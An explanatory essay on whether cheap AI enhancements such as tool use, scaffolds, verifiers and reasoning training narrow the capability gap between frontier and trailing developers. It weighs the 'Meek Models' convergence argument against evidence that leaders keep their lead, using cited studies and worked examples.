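# Do cheap AI enhancements narrow the gap between frontier and trailing developers?

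## What cheap enhancements are and how a gap between developers is measured

A cheap enhancement is a technique that improves an AI model's performance after its main training run, at a small fraction of that run's cost. One example is teaching a finished model to use a web browser. Another is having it answer the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. A frontier developer has models that are among the most capable at a given date. A trailing developer's best model is weaker, usually because the developer has less computing power, or "compute". Both can afford cheap enhancements, so whether the gap between them narrows depends on how much the techniques improve each developer's models and on how one measures the gap.

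### How developers make a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the network's internal connection strengths (its weights) gradually come to capture general patterns. The result is a base model, which is the model after its main, expensive training run and before any enhancements. In post-training, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Finally, they build software around the model so that it can, for example, search the web or run code.

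The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published how much computing these stages took. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single chip) for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek gave V3 its reasoning ability by training it on the outputs of another of its own models, and the 5,000 hours presumably leave out the computing used to make that other model. Direct reasoning training took more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 chips running for about 198 hours to produce a first version, R1-Zero, then about 80 hours for R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. That is about 147,000 GPU hours in total, or about 5% of what V3 took.

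Cost figures like these cover the successful run but leave out much of the trial and error. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with openly documented training, reports that post-training took about nine days. The developers had to run each stage several times to find good settings, because there is less theory to guide post-training than pre-training. Repeated testing of intermediate versions also used a noticeable share of the compute.

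Post-training is also no longer always small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI scaled up post-training for GPT-5 because it offered better returns at the margin. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which compares ways of splitting a budget at a range of model sizes, finds that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total grows. "Cheap" therefore describes the cost of a later step relative to the cost of the main run, so a technique that is cheap for one developer can be a major expense for another.

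### The kinds of enhancement

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the techniques then in use and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools: a developer fine-tunes a model to call on a calculator or a search engine when a question needs one.
- Prompting: a user changes the text that goes into the model, for instance by asking it to work through a problem step by step.
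- Scaffolding: a scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. AutoGPT, a program popular in 2023, had GPT-4 write its own list of sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out.
- Choosing among solutions: the model produces many answers and a rule picks one. If fifty attempts at a problem end in 5 and twenty end in 4, majority voting submits 5.
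- Better fine-tuning data: the makers of Minerva, a mathematics model, cleaned scientific papers in a way that preserved the equations, which standard cleaning often garbles, and fine-tuned an existing model on the result.

These kinds of enhancement overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers, but their costs arise at different times. A developer pays for fine-tuning once, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training. Generating a hundred answers and keeping one needs no retraining, but it multiplies the cost of every use. The added cost is minor for someone showing that a model can do a task once, but significant for a company serving millions of people.

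Reasoning training became central only after that survey. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in 2024. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, without needing a prompt to work step by step. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer and automatically reward correct ones, so over many rounds the model shifts towards methods that produce them. Part of the improvement comes from the training and part from the longer answers, which take more compute each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes roughly equal parts to the two in the one model family where it could separate them, though on limited data.

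### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement, and measure its performance p on some benchmark (a standard test).
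2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Both models should get the most out of their compute, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts that would do.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute) scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a search tool. Without the tool, larger models of the same family need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 55%. The tool's gain on this test is 5, because it raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

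The third step is the hardest, because nobody trains a very large model just to make this comparison. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly looked for published cases in which a small enhanced model beat a large plain one. Such cases give a lower bound. If the large model used 20 times the compute and still lost, the enhancement is worth more than a 20-fold increase in compute. For reasoning models, Epoch AI instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much more pre-training would have matched o1. The estimate was around tenfold on the science and mathematics tests where it had data.

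A gain is specific to one benchmark and one family of models. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation, whereas more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, so a gain of 5 on one test is worth less than a fivefold larger training run. The measure is also unreliable at the extremes. If extra compute barely changes a test's score, a modest enhancement will show an enormous gain. And if a task requires running code or storing memories, no model of any size can do it unaided, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues left many scaffolds without a figure for this reason, which limits the measure's usefulness because much of current AI use relies on scaffolds.

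The gain can change with the scale of the model, which matters when comparing developers. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally well define the gain in reverse, as the factor by which a developer could cut compute, add the enhancement and lose no performance. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. In the invented case, a constant gain of 5 would let an enhanced model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP match the plain model's 40%. But if small models cannot learn to use the tool, the developer with a fifth of the compute gets no benefit from it, even though the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is still 5.

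### Who trails

Some trailing developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, are rival laboratories that pre-train their own models on smaller budgets. Others adapt a model that someone else has released instead of pre-training their own. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a programming tool, began this way. Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2* how Cursor further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model on code-heavy data and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

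Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, shows that adapting an existing model can take far more compute than a cheap enhancement. *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, reports that 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own later training. If the remaining 15% covers Moonshot's training of the original model, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot. Companies that adapt models can also go on to train their own. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announces that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

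Cursor could do this because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Much of the evidence on trailing developers compares open models with closed ones, because those are the categories with data, but openness is an imperfect guide to which developers are trailing. Epoch AI's table of models contains many exceptions. Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed, although it scored below the American frontier of the time. OpenAI, a frontier developer, released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before its much stronger closed model GPT-5. Comparing open and closed models therefore measures what developers choose to release as well as what they can build.

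### Four ways to measure the distance

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and enhancements. A developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP and has methods worth a factor of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which asked how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018. The first measure of the gap is the frontier developer's effective compute divided by the trailing developer's. Suppose the frontier developer trains with ten times as much compute. If an enhancement has a gain of 5 for both, the ratio stays at 10. If the gain is 5 for the frontier developer and 2 for the trailing one, the ratio rises to 25, and if those gains are swapped, it falls to 4.

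The ratio is hard to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that any figure for effective compute is relative to a chosen measure of performance, so a different test can give a different ratio. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, warns that better methods may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than they create new ones at the frontier, and that a single number for effective compute doesn't show this difference.

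Time lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the level that a trailing model has now. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, fitted to results on many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. To decide this, Epoch AI refits the index on many resampled sets of results and counts the two models as level if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model instead had to have the higher central estimate, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months rather than four. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

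The score gap, a simpler measure, is the difference between the best frontier score and the best trailing score on the same date. It doesn't require past scores, but it depends on the test's scale, and a gap of 8 points means little unless we know what difference in capability 8 points represent.

A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability at which a model becomes useful for a given serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The quantity of interest here is the date on which a given developer's model passes that level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes three actors with large, medium and small budgets who reach the same "Capability X" at different times. The paper distinguishes performance, a hard metric that rises smoothly, from capability, the ability to solve real problems, which may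 appear abruptly. Smoothly rising scores can therefore give poor warning that a model is about to pass a threshold.

One event can change these four quantities in different ways. Suppose that every tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, that effective compute grows tenfold a year at both developers, and that the leader has ten times as much as the follower. The score gap is then 10 points and the time lag is 12 months. If both adopt an enhancement with a gain of 5, both scores jump by 7 points. The ratio is still 10 and the score gap is still 10 points. But the follower is now only 3 points below the leader's old score. The leader had the follower's new score less than four months earlier, so the time lag drops from 12 months to under four. It returns to 12 a year later. The follower will also pass the leader's old score in under four months instead of 12, so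 it will cross any threshold at that level about eight months sooner.

The question of whether cheap enhancements narrow the gap has three parts. Do they lower or raise the ratio of frontier developers' effective compute to trailing developers'? Do they shrink the time lag and the score gap permanently or only temporarily? How much sooner do they bring a trailing developer past a given capability threshold?

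## The case that cheap enhancements let trailing developers catch up

Enhancements cost so little that a developer with a modest budget can afford them, and some improve a model as much as a far larger training run would. Low cost alone would not close the gap, because the leaders can afford the same techniques. The case for catching up therefore also depends on the leaders getting diminishing returns from their extra compute.

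### What a small budget can buy

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues predates reasoning training and covers models that are now several generations old, but it put numbers on the claim about cost. Most of the techniques it covers had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning was cheap, but the extra cost of running the model ranged from nothing to about 100 times, with one entry at 200. Some of the estimates:

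| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting to reason step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
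| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

The verifier entry comes from 2021 work by Karl Cobbe and colleagues on school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters attempted 7,500 training problems, 100 times each. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to predict whether a given solution was correct, and called the result a verifier. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 candidate solutions, the verifier rated them, and the system submitted the highest-rated one.

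This system beat a 175-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute, which puts the verifier's gain above 26. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 150 million tokens (word fragments), against 300 billion in the original training, hence the figure of 0.05%. But the system takes more compute to run. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one, so each answer took nearly eight times as much as a single answer from the large model.

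Scaffolds have become much more elaborate since then. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a wrapper?*, used a public leaderboard that runs 18 models under several scaffolds each. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which they compare to roughly two years of the usual fall in prices. But some models got worse after a switch, and the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The researchers think it conceivable that good scaffolds could erode the advantage of expensive models, but they consider greater concentration more likely.

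By these figures, a developer with a twentieth of a leader's compute might make up the difference with one well-chosen technique, at least against the leader's unenhanced model and on a test that suits the technique. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could pay, and infer that many more actors can improve a frontier model than can train one. They do not claim that trailing developers will catch up with the leaders.

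### How far to trust the gains

Davidson and colleagues place little confidence in any single estimate, partly because many of the large models they used for comparison had trained on too little text for their size. Better-trained large models would have been harder to beat, so the estimated gains would have been lower. For example, the original estimate of over 9 for step-by-step prompting relied on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, the gains on seven tests were only between 1.2 and 2. (An eighth test gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.) Part of the drop comes from the choice of tests, since the second set included less mathematics.

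The choice of benchmark can also exaggerate a technique's benefit. One of the highest figures in the survey, over 3,900, is for training a model to follow instructions using human feedback. It is based on how often human raters preferred the model's answers, which is what the training optimised for. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. Three techniques each worth a tenfold increase in compute would then be worth a thousandfold increase, which Davidson and colleagues think unlikely, though they had too little data to measure the overlap. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for SaferAI, a risk-assessment group, also found the data insufficient and called for experiments on how well enhancements combine. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the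 gains from several changes to the pre-training of small language models, first separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

Even with these discounts, a gain of 2 or 3 for under 1% of the training cost is a bargain. That is also true for the leader, so the case depends on its second claim as well.

### The "Meek Models" argument

The most explicit version of that claim comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows every year with a "meek" developer whose spending never grows. They measure both by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human text. Lower is better. They assume the "Chinchilla" scaling law, an empirical relationship between loss L and training compute C in FLOP:

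L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the improvements are large at first and very small later.

Three growth rates complete the model. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. Better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. Both developers benefit from these, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year on a flat budget. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, for a total of about 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is:

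Gap = 1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually do the same. Gundlach and colleagues start both developers at $1,000, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. Working through the equation with their values gives:

| Years | Leader's spending on training | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
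| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. In general, if g is the yearly growth from hardware and algorithms together, i is the yearly growth in the leader's spending and α is the exponent (0.155 here), the peak comes at:

t = ln[ln(g × i) / ln(g)] / (α × ln(i))

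The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so the peak always comes the same number of years after a given budget was enough to build the best model in the world. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the model's peak falls in the early to mid 2020s. The gap closes much more slowly than it opens, and after ten years it is still more than 40% of its maximum. The timing is sensitive to the scaling law. With the exponent of 0.057 that researchers used before Chinchilla, the peak comes after about ten years.

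Under the same equation, a cheap enhancement that multiplied both developers' effective compute by 5 would shrink the gap in loss by 22%, because both would move to a flatter part of the curve. On a scale where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the same gain would leave the gap unchanged. So whether shared enhancements favour the trailing developer depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

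Many trailing developers do not train from scratch, and Gundlach and colleagues expect even faster convergence for someone who only runs models on a fixed budget. They assume that the size of model this user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so the user can soon run the best model available. This assumes the user can obtain such models, or compact versions made by distillation.

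Their data fit this second prediction better than the first. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. They had only parameter counts as a proxy for training budgets, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing, a result they call inconclusive.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a later study, also gives only partial support. It finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag, and suggests that diminishing returns may let weaker models catch up. In one of its regressions, about 36% of a model's shortfall in a category carried over to the developer's next model. Because that regression compares each developer with its own average in the category, it is good evidence that developers fix their weak spots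 but much weaker evidence that weak developers catch up with strong ones.

### Does a small difference in loss mean a small difference in ability?

The argument needs a link between a model's loss and its usefulness, and Gundlach and colleagues offer two. First, they fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and find that the gap in scores also opens and then closes. Second, they consider tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The leader keeps its advantage for longer on these tasks, but the gap still closes. The fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher, so the ceiling partly reflects which models the data included.

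They also ask how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens at the widest gap in the table and 30 after ten years. The number grows, as they say, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so such an observer could still easily tell the models apart. They also acknowledge that models with nearly the same average loss can differ greatly in skill. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so a model can fail at arithmetic with little effect on its loss.

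The fullest published reply is *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three who wrote the original paper. It proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run, provided that the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If it has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

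However, the same ability can often be measured on a scale with a limit or on one without. Suppose a programmer checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually serve this programmer almost as well as expensive ones. Another programmer wants to hand over the longest possible task, and that length has no limit. If a task takes many steps and any error ruins it, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish.

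Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified projection of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. They start both developers level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and move the follower along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed. Their formula gives the following figures, which illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts:

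| | End of 2026 | Start of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's time horizon | 8 hours | 320 hours |
| Follower's time horizon | 1.1 hours | 8 hours |
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 86% | 99% |
| Follower's success on one-hour tasks | 53% | 86% |

Between the same two developers, the gap in success rates falls from 33 percentage points to 13, while the gap in time horizons grows from 7 hours to more than 300.

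This makes evidence of diminishing returns on benchmarks hard to interpret. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that, at the high end, each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. But its fitted curve flattens near 95%, and gains on any test with a maximum score will shrink as models approach that maximum. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, which takes roughly 90 times as much compute under the Chinchilla law.

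A limited measure is sometimes the right one. A budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans at chess. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to match the best in some fields and expensive ones to stay ahead in others. That seems a fair reading of the mathematics, and it is a considerably weaker claim than the one in the original paper's title.

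### What if leaders spend faster, or keep their methods to themselves?

The Meek Models argument already includes exponential growth in the leader's budget, and faster growth would widen the gap only temporarily. If the leader's spending grew tenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold, the gap in loss would peak at 0.30 instead of 0.20 and then close as before. The leader's loss cannot fall below the floor, so the gap can never exceed the follower's distance from that floor, which is 0.10 after ten years regardless of the leader's spending. Gundlach and colleagues also tried halting the growth in the leader's spending after five years and found little effect.

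The argument is much more sensitive to how fast the follower improves. It assumes that new algorithms help everyone equally. If they multiplied the follower's effective compute by only 1.4 a year, while the leader's grew as before, the gap after ten years would be 0.29 instead of 0.09.

There are good reasons to doubt that progress is shared so evenly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and with smaller developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold. This is strong evidence that matching earlier models comes to require far less compute. But among major developers, company-specific methods contributed about as much to the fall as methods shared across the field.

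Large developers may also get more out of the same published idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to match the older design at a modest level of performance, and about a 29th at a more demanding level. Extrapolating from these small experiments, the paper suggests that a decade of new algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more compute-efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with thousands of times at the frontier.

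Fogelson and colleagues reply to both points. An advantage that grows with scale works like faster growth in the leader's budget, which delays convergence on limited measures but does not prevent it. Secret methods slow the follower down, but the result still holds as long as some progress continues to spread. Both replies hold in the long run, but they are of little help to a developer that needs to catch up within a few years. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap can widen for a substantial period first.

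### New kinds of training

The floor of 1.7 exists because the task is to predict a fixed body of human text, and a model can only get so good at that. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds for models that learn by reinforcement learning or from AI-generated data, since these models can acquire skills that go beyond imitating people. This is a serious gap because reasoning training, now among the most important enhancements, rewards models for solving problems, and nobody has established a comparable floor for that. The supporting evidence doesn't fill the gap, since Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis and the experiments on algorithms cover only innovations up to 2023.

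Competition raises a related problem, because a small edge in skill can decide most matches in a game, so a player with ever more compute may keep pulling away from its rival. Gundlach and colleagues respond that returns may diminish again as both sides approach perfect play. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that when only the best performer gets paid, as with a contract that goes to the top-scoring model, the leader can keep winning with an advantage too small to matter otherwise.

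The argument extends more naturally to the other source of reasoning models' gains, the extra compute they use when answering. If that compute works as a multiplier on training compute, as in one common model, the same diminishing returns apply to it. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence of these diminishing returns: time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but using more compute on each task has so far lengthened them by less and less.

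## The case that frontier developers keep their lead

Frontier developers may keep their lead because they can use the same improvements as everyone else. A technique that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets a large developer build a better one, so the leader can stay in front even as everyone improves. The case for catching up relies on leaders getting less and less from their extra compute.

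### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first made this argument about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which examines whether methods that learn more from each example would erode the advantage of data-rich firms. Let f(d) be the performance of a system trained on d examples. A more efficient method changes this to f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, as if every firm had more data. Each firm then needs less data to reach a given performance and gets higher performance from the data it has. If all firms can use the method and nothing else changes, the firm with the most data still has the best system.

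Pilz and colleagues carried the argument over to money and compute, in a paper that the AI conference AAAI published in 2025. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how much compute b this buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines what performance p the compute produces:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Both have an access effect, which lowers the investment needed to reach a given performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance that a given investment buys. If efficiency doubles, a developer with $10 million can spend $5 million on a model that used to cost $10 million, or spend the full $10 million on one that used to cost $20 million.

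The model is about training budgets, but a cheap enhancement fits into it as an improvement in f_a that costs very little. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives figures that show both effects. Xiaomi applied reinforcement learning to both models and measured them on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Cost of the training |
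| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48.7 | 65.7 | $0.9 million |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58.4 | 72.6 | $2.6 million |

After the training, Flash scored well above Pro's starting level, but Pro had also improved and was still ahead. The gap shrank from 9.7 points to 6.9, but the relative difference in failure rates hardly changed. Flash failed about 23% more often than Pro before the training and about 25% more often after it.

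Developers keep their ranking in this model, but the gap between them may change, depending on how an improvement works. Tucker and colleagues distinguish methods that multiply the value of everyone's data from methods that work like giving everyone the same extra amount. The same distinction can apply to compute. If a leader has 100 units and a follower has 10, doubling both leaves the ratio at 10, but adding 10 units to each gives 110 and 20, and the ratio falls to 5.5. An enhancement with the same compute-equivalent gain for everyone is a multiplier, so it doesn't change the ratio. A dataset or model released to the public is probably closer to an addition, which is worth much more to a developer that started with little.

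### Three actors and "Capability X"

Pilz and colleagues illustrate their model with a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a fixed level. At the start, nobody can afford to train such a model. Efficiency then improves for all three, and the large investor's next model passes the level. The other two also have better models, but they still fall short. After further improvements the secondary actor reaches Capability X, and later the individual does too. By then the large investor has a far stronger model and may have discovered other capabilities that nobody else has.

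Until the secondary actor reaches Capability X, the large investor can sell it with little or no competition. Tucker and colleagues add that the same improvement is often worth more to a large firm. If a better system raises user engagement by 5%, a firm with many users earns more from it than a firm with few. The large firm can invest these earnings in its next model. The formal model leaves out this reinvestment because it holds budgets constant.

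### Relaxing the assumptions

In the example, budgets are constant, all three actors get every improvement at the same time, each can use only models it has trained itself, and performance has no ceiling. Changing some of these assumptions would help leaders, and changing others would help followers.

Growing budgets help leaders because leaders have increased their spending fastest. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Better efficiency may encourage this growth. In an early 2025 article on DeepSeek, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms make very large training runs more attractive by increasing what they can achieve. The compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold. This correlation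 doesn't prove that one trend caused the other, but it is evidence against the idea that efficiency leads developers to spend less. Epoch AI expects the pattern to end if further gains in capability come to have little economic value.

Unequal access to improvements also tends to help leaders. They can hire more researchers, and some design their own chips. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Followers then have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or work them out independently.

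Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for it by being more inventive. A shortage of compute forces them to look for savings, and a risky idea that fails costs less on a small training run. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several notable new methods. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Major advances such as the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

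Followers have been better at copying. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and DeepSeek-R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. But even a follower that knew a leader's method on release day might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their work. Epoch AI concludes that neither invention nor copying is likely to offset a tenfold difference in compute. This is an informed judgement from limited evidence, and Epoch AI is less confident about followers that train on a leader's outputs.

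Small developers may also find it hard to tell which methods are worth copying. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that some methods that look better with little compute do worse with a lot, because methods level off at different levels of performance. However, the researchers could predict the final performance of a long run quite accurately from its early stages. If that holds generally, a developer can compare methods without paying for a full run of each.

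Performance ceilings help followers catch up, because a leader near the ceiling gains little from further efficiency improvements. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Usefulness can also hit a ceiling before performance does. A voice-controlled application with a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. Diminishing returns also help followers, but less than ceilings do. A firm that loses its technical lead can still keep its customers, for instance because switching is inconvenient.

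The most important exception is access to other people's models. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, anyone could start from a model they could not have afforded to train. Such access, whether through release or theft, breaks the link between investment and performance that the theoretical model depends on. Access through a developer's own service is more limited, since the developer can charge for it, restrict it or withdraw it. How much released models help trailing developers depends on what leaders and other well-funded developers choose to release, and they can keep their best models closed.

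### Reasoning training gets more expensive

A large budget gives a developer little advantage with a technique that costs almost nothing, and reasoning training was roughly like that at first. Epoch AI estimates that, until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

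With returns like these, the leaders had good reason to spend more. Tripling post-training adds only about 2% to the cost of training when post-training is a hundredth the size of pre-training, but doubles the total cost once the two are equal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't last much more than another year.

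GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In the final training run, cheap enhancements beat scale, but developing them was expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also thinks OpenAI would have needed more time, data and experiments to apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It therefore saw GPT-5 as a temporary exception and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

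Each further improvement from reinforcement learning also takes more compute. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same amount to a model's score until performance began to level off. Each gain of the same size therefore took about ten times as much compute as the one before. For the smallest model in the comparison, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These were tiny models that only played chess, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to frontier models.

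The evidence from frontier models is thinner. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI warns that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved a lot since. It agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer, more expensive answers, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

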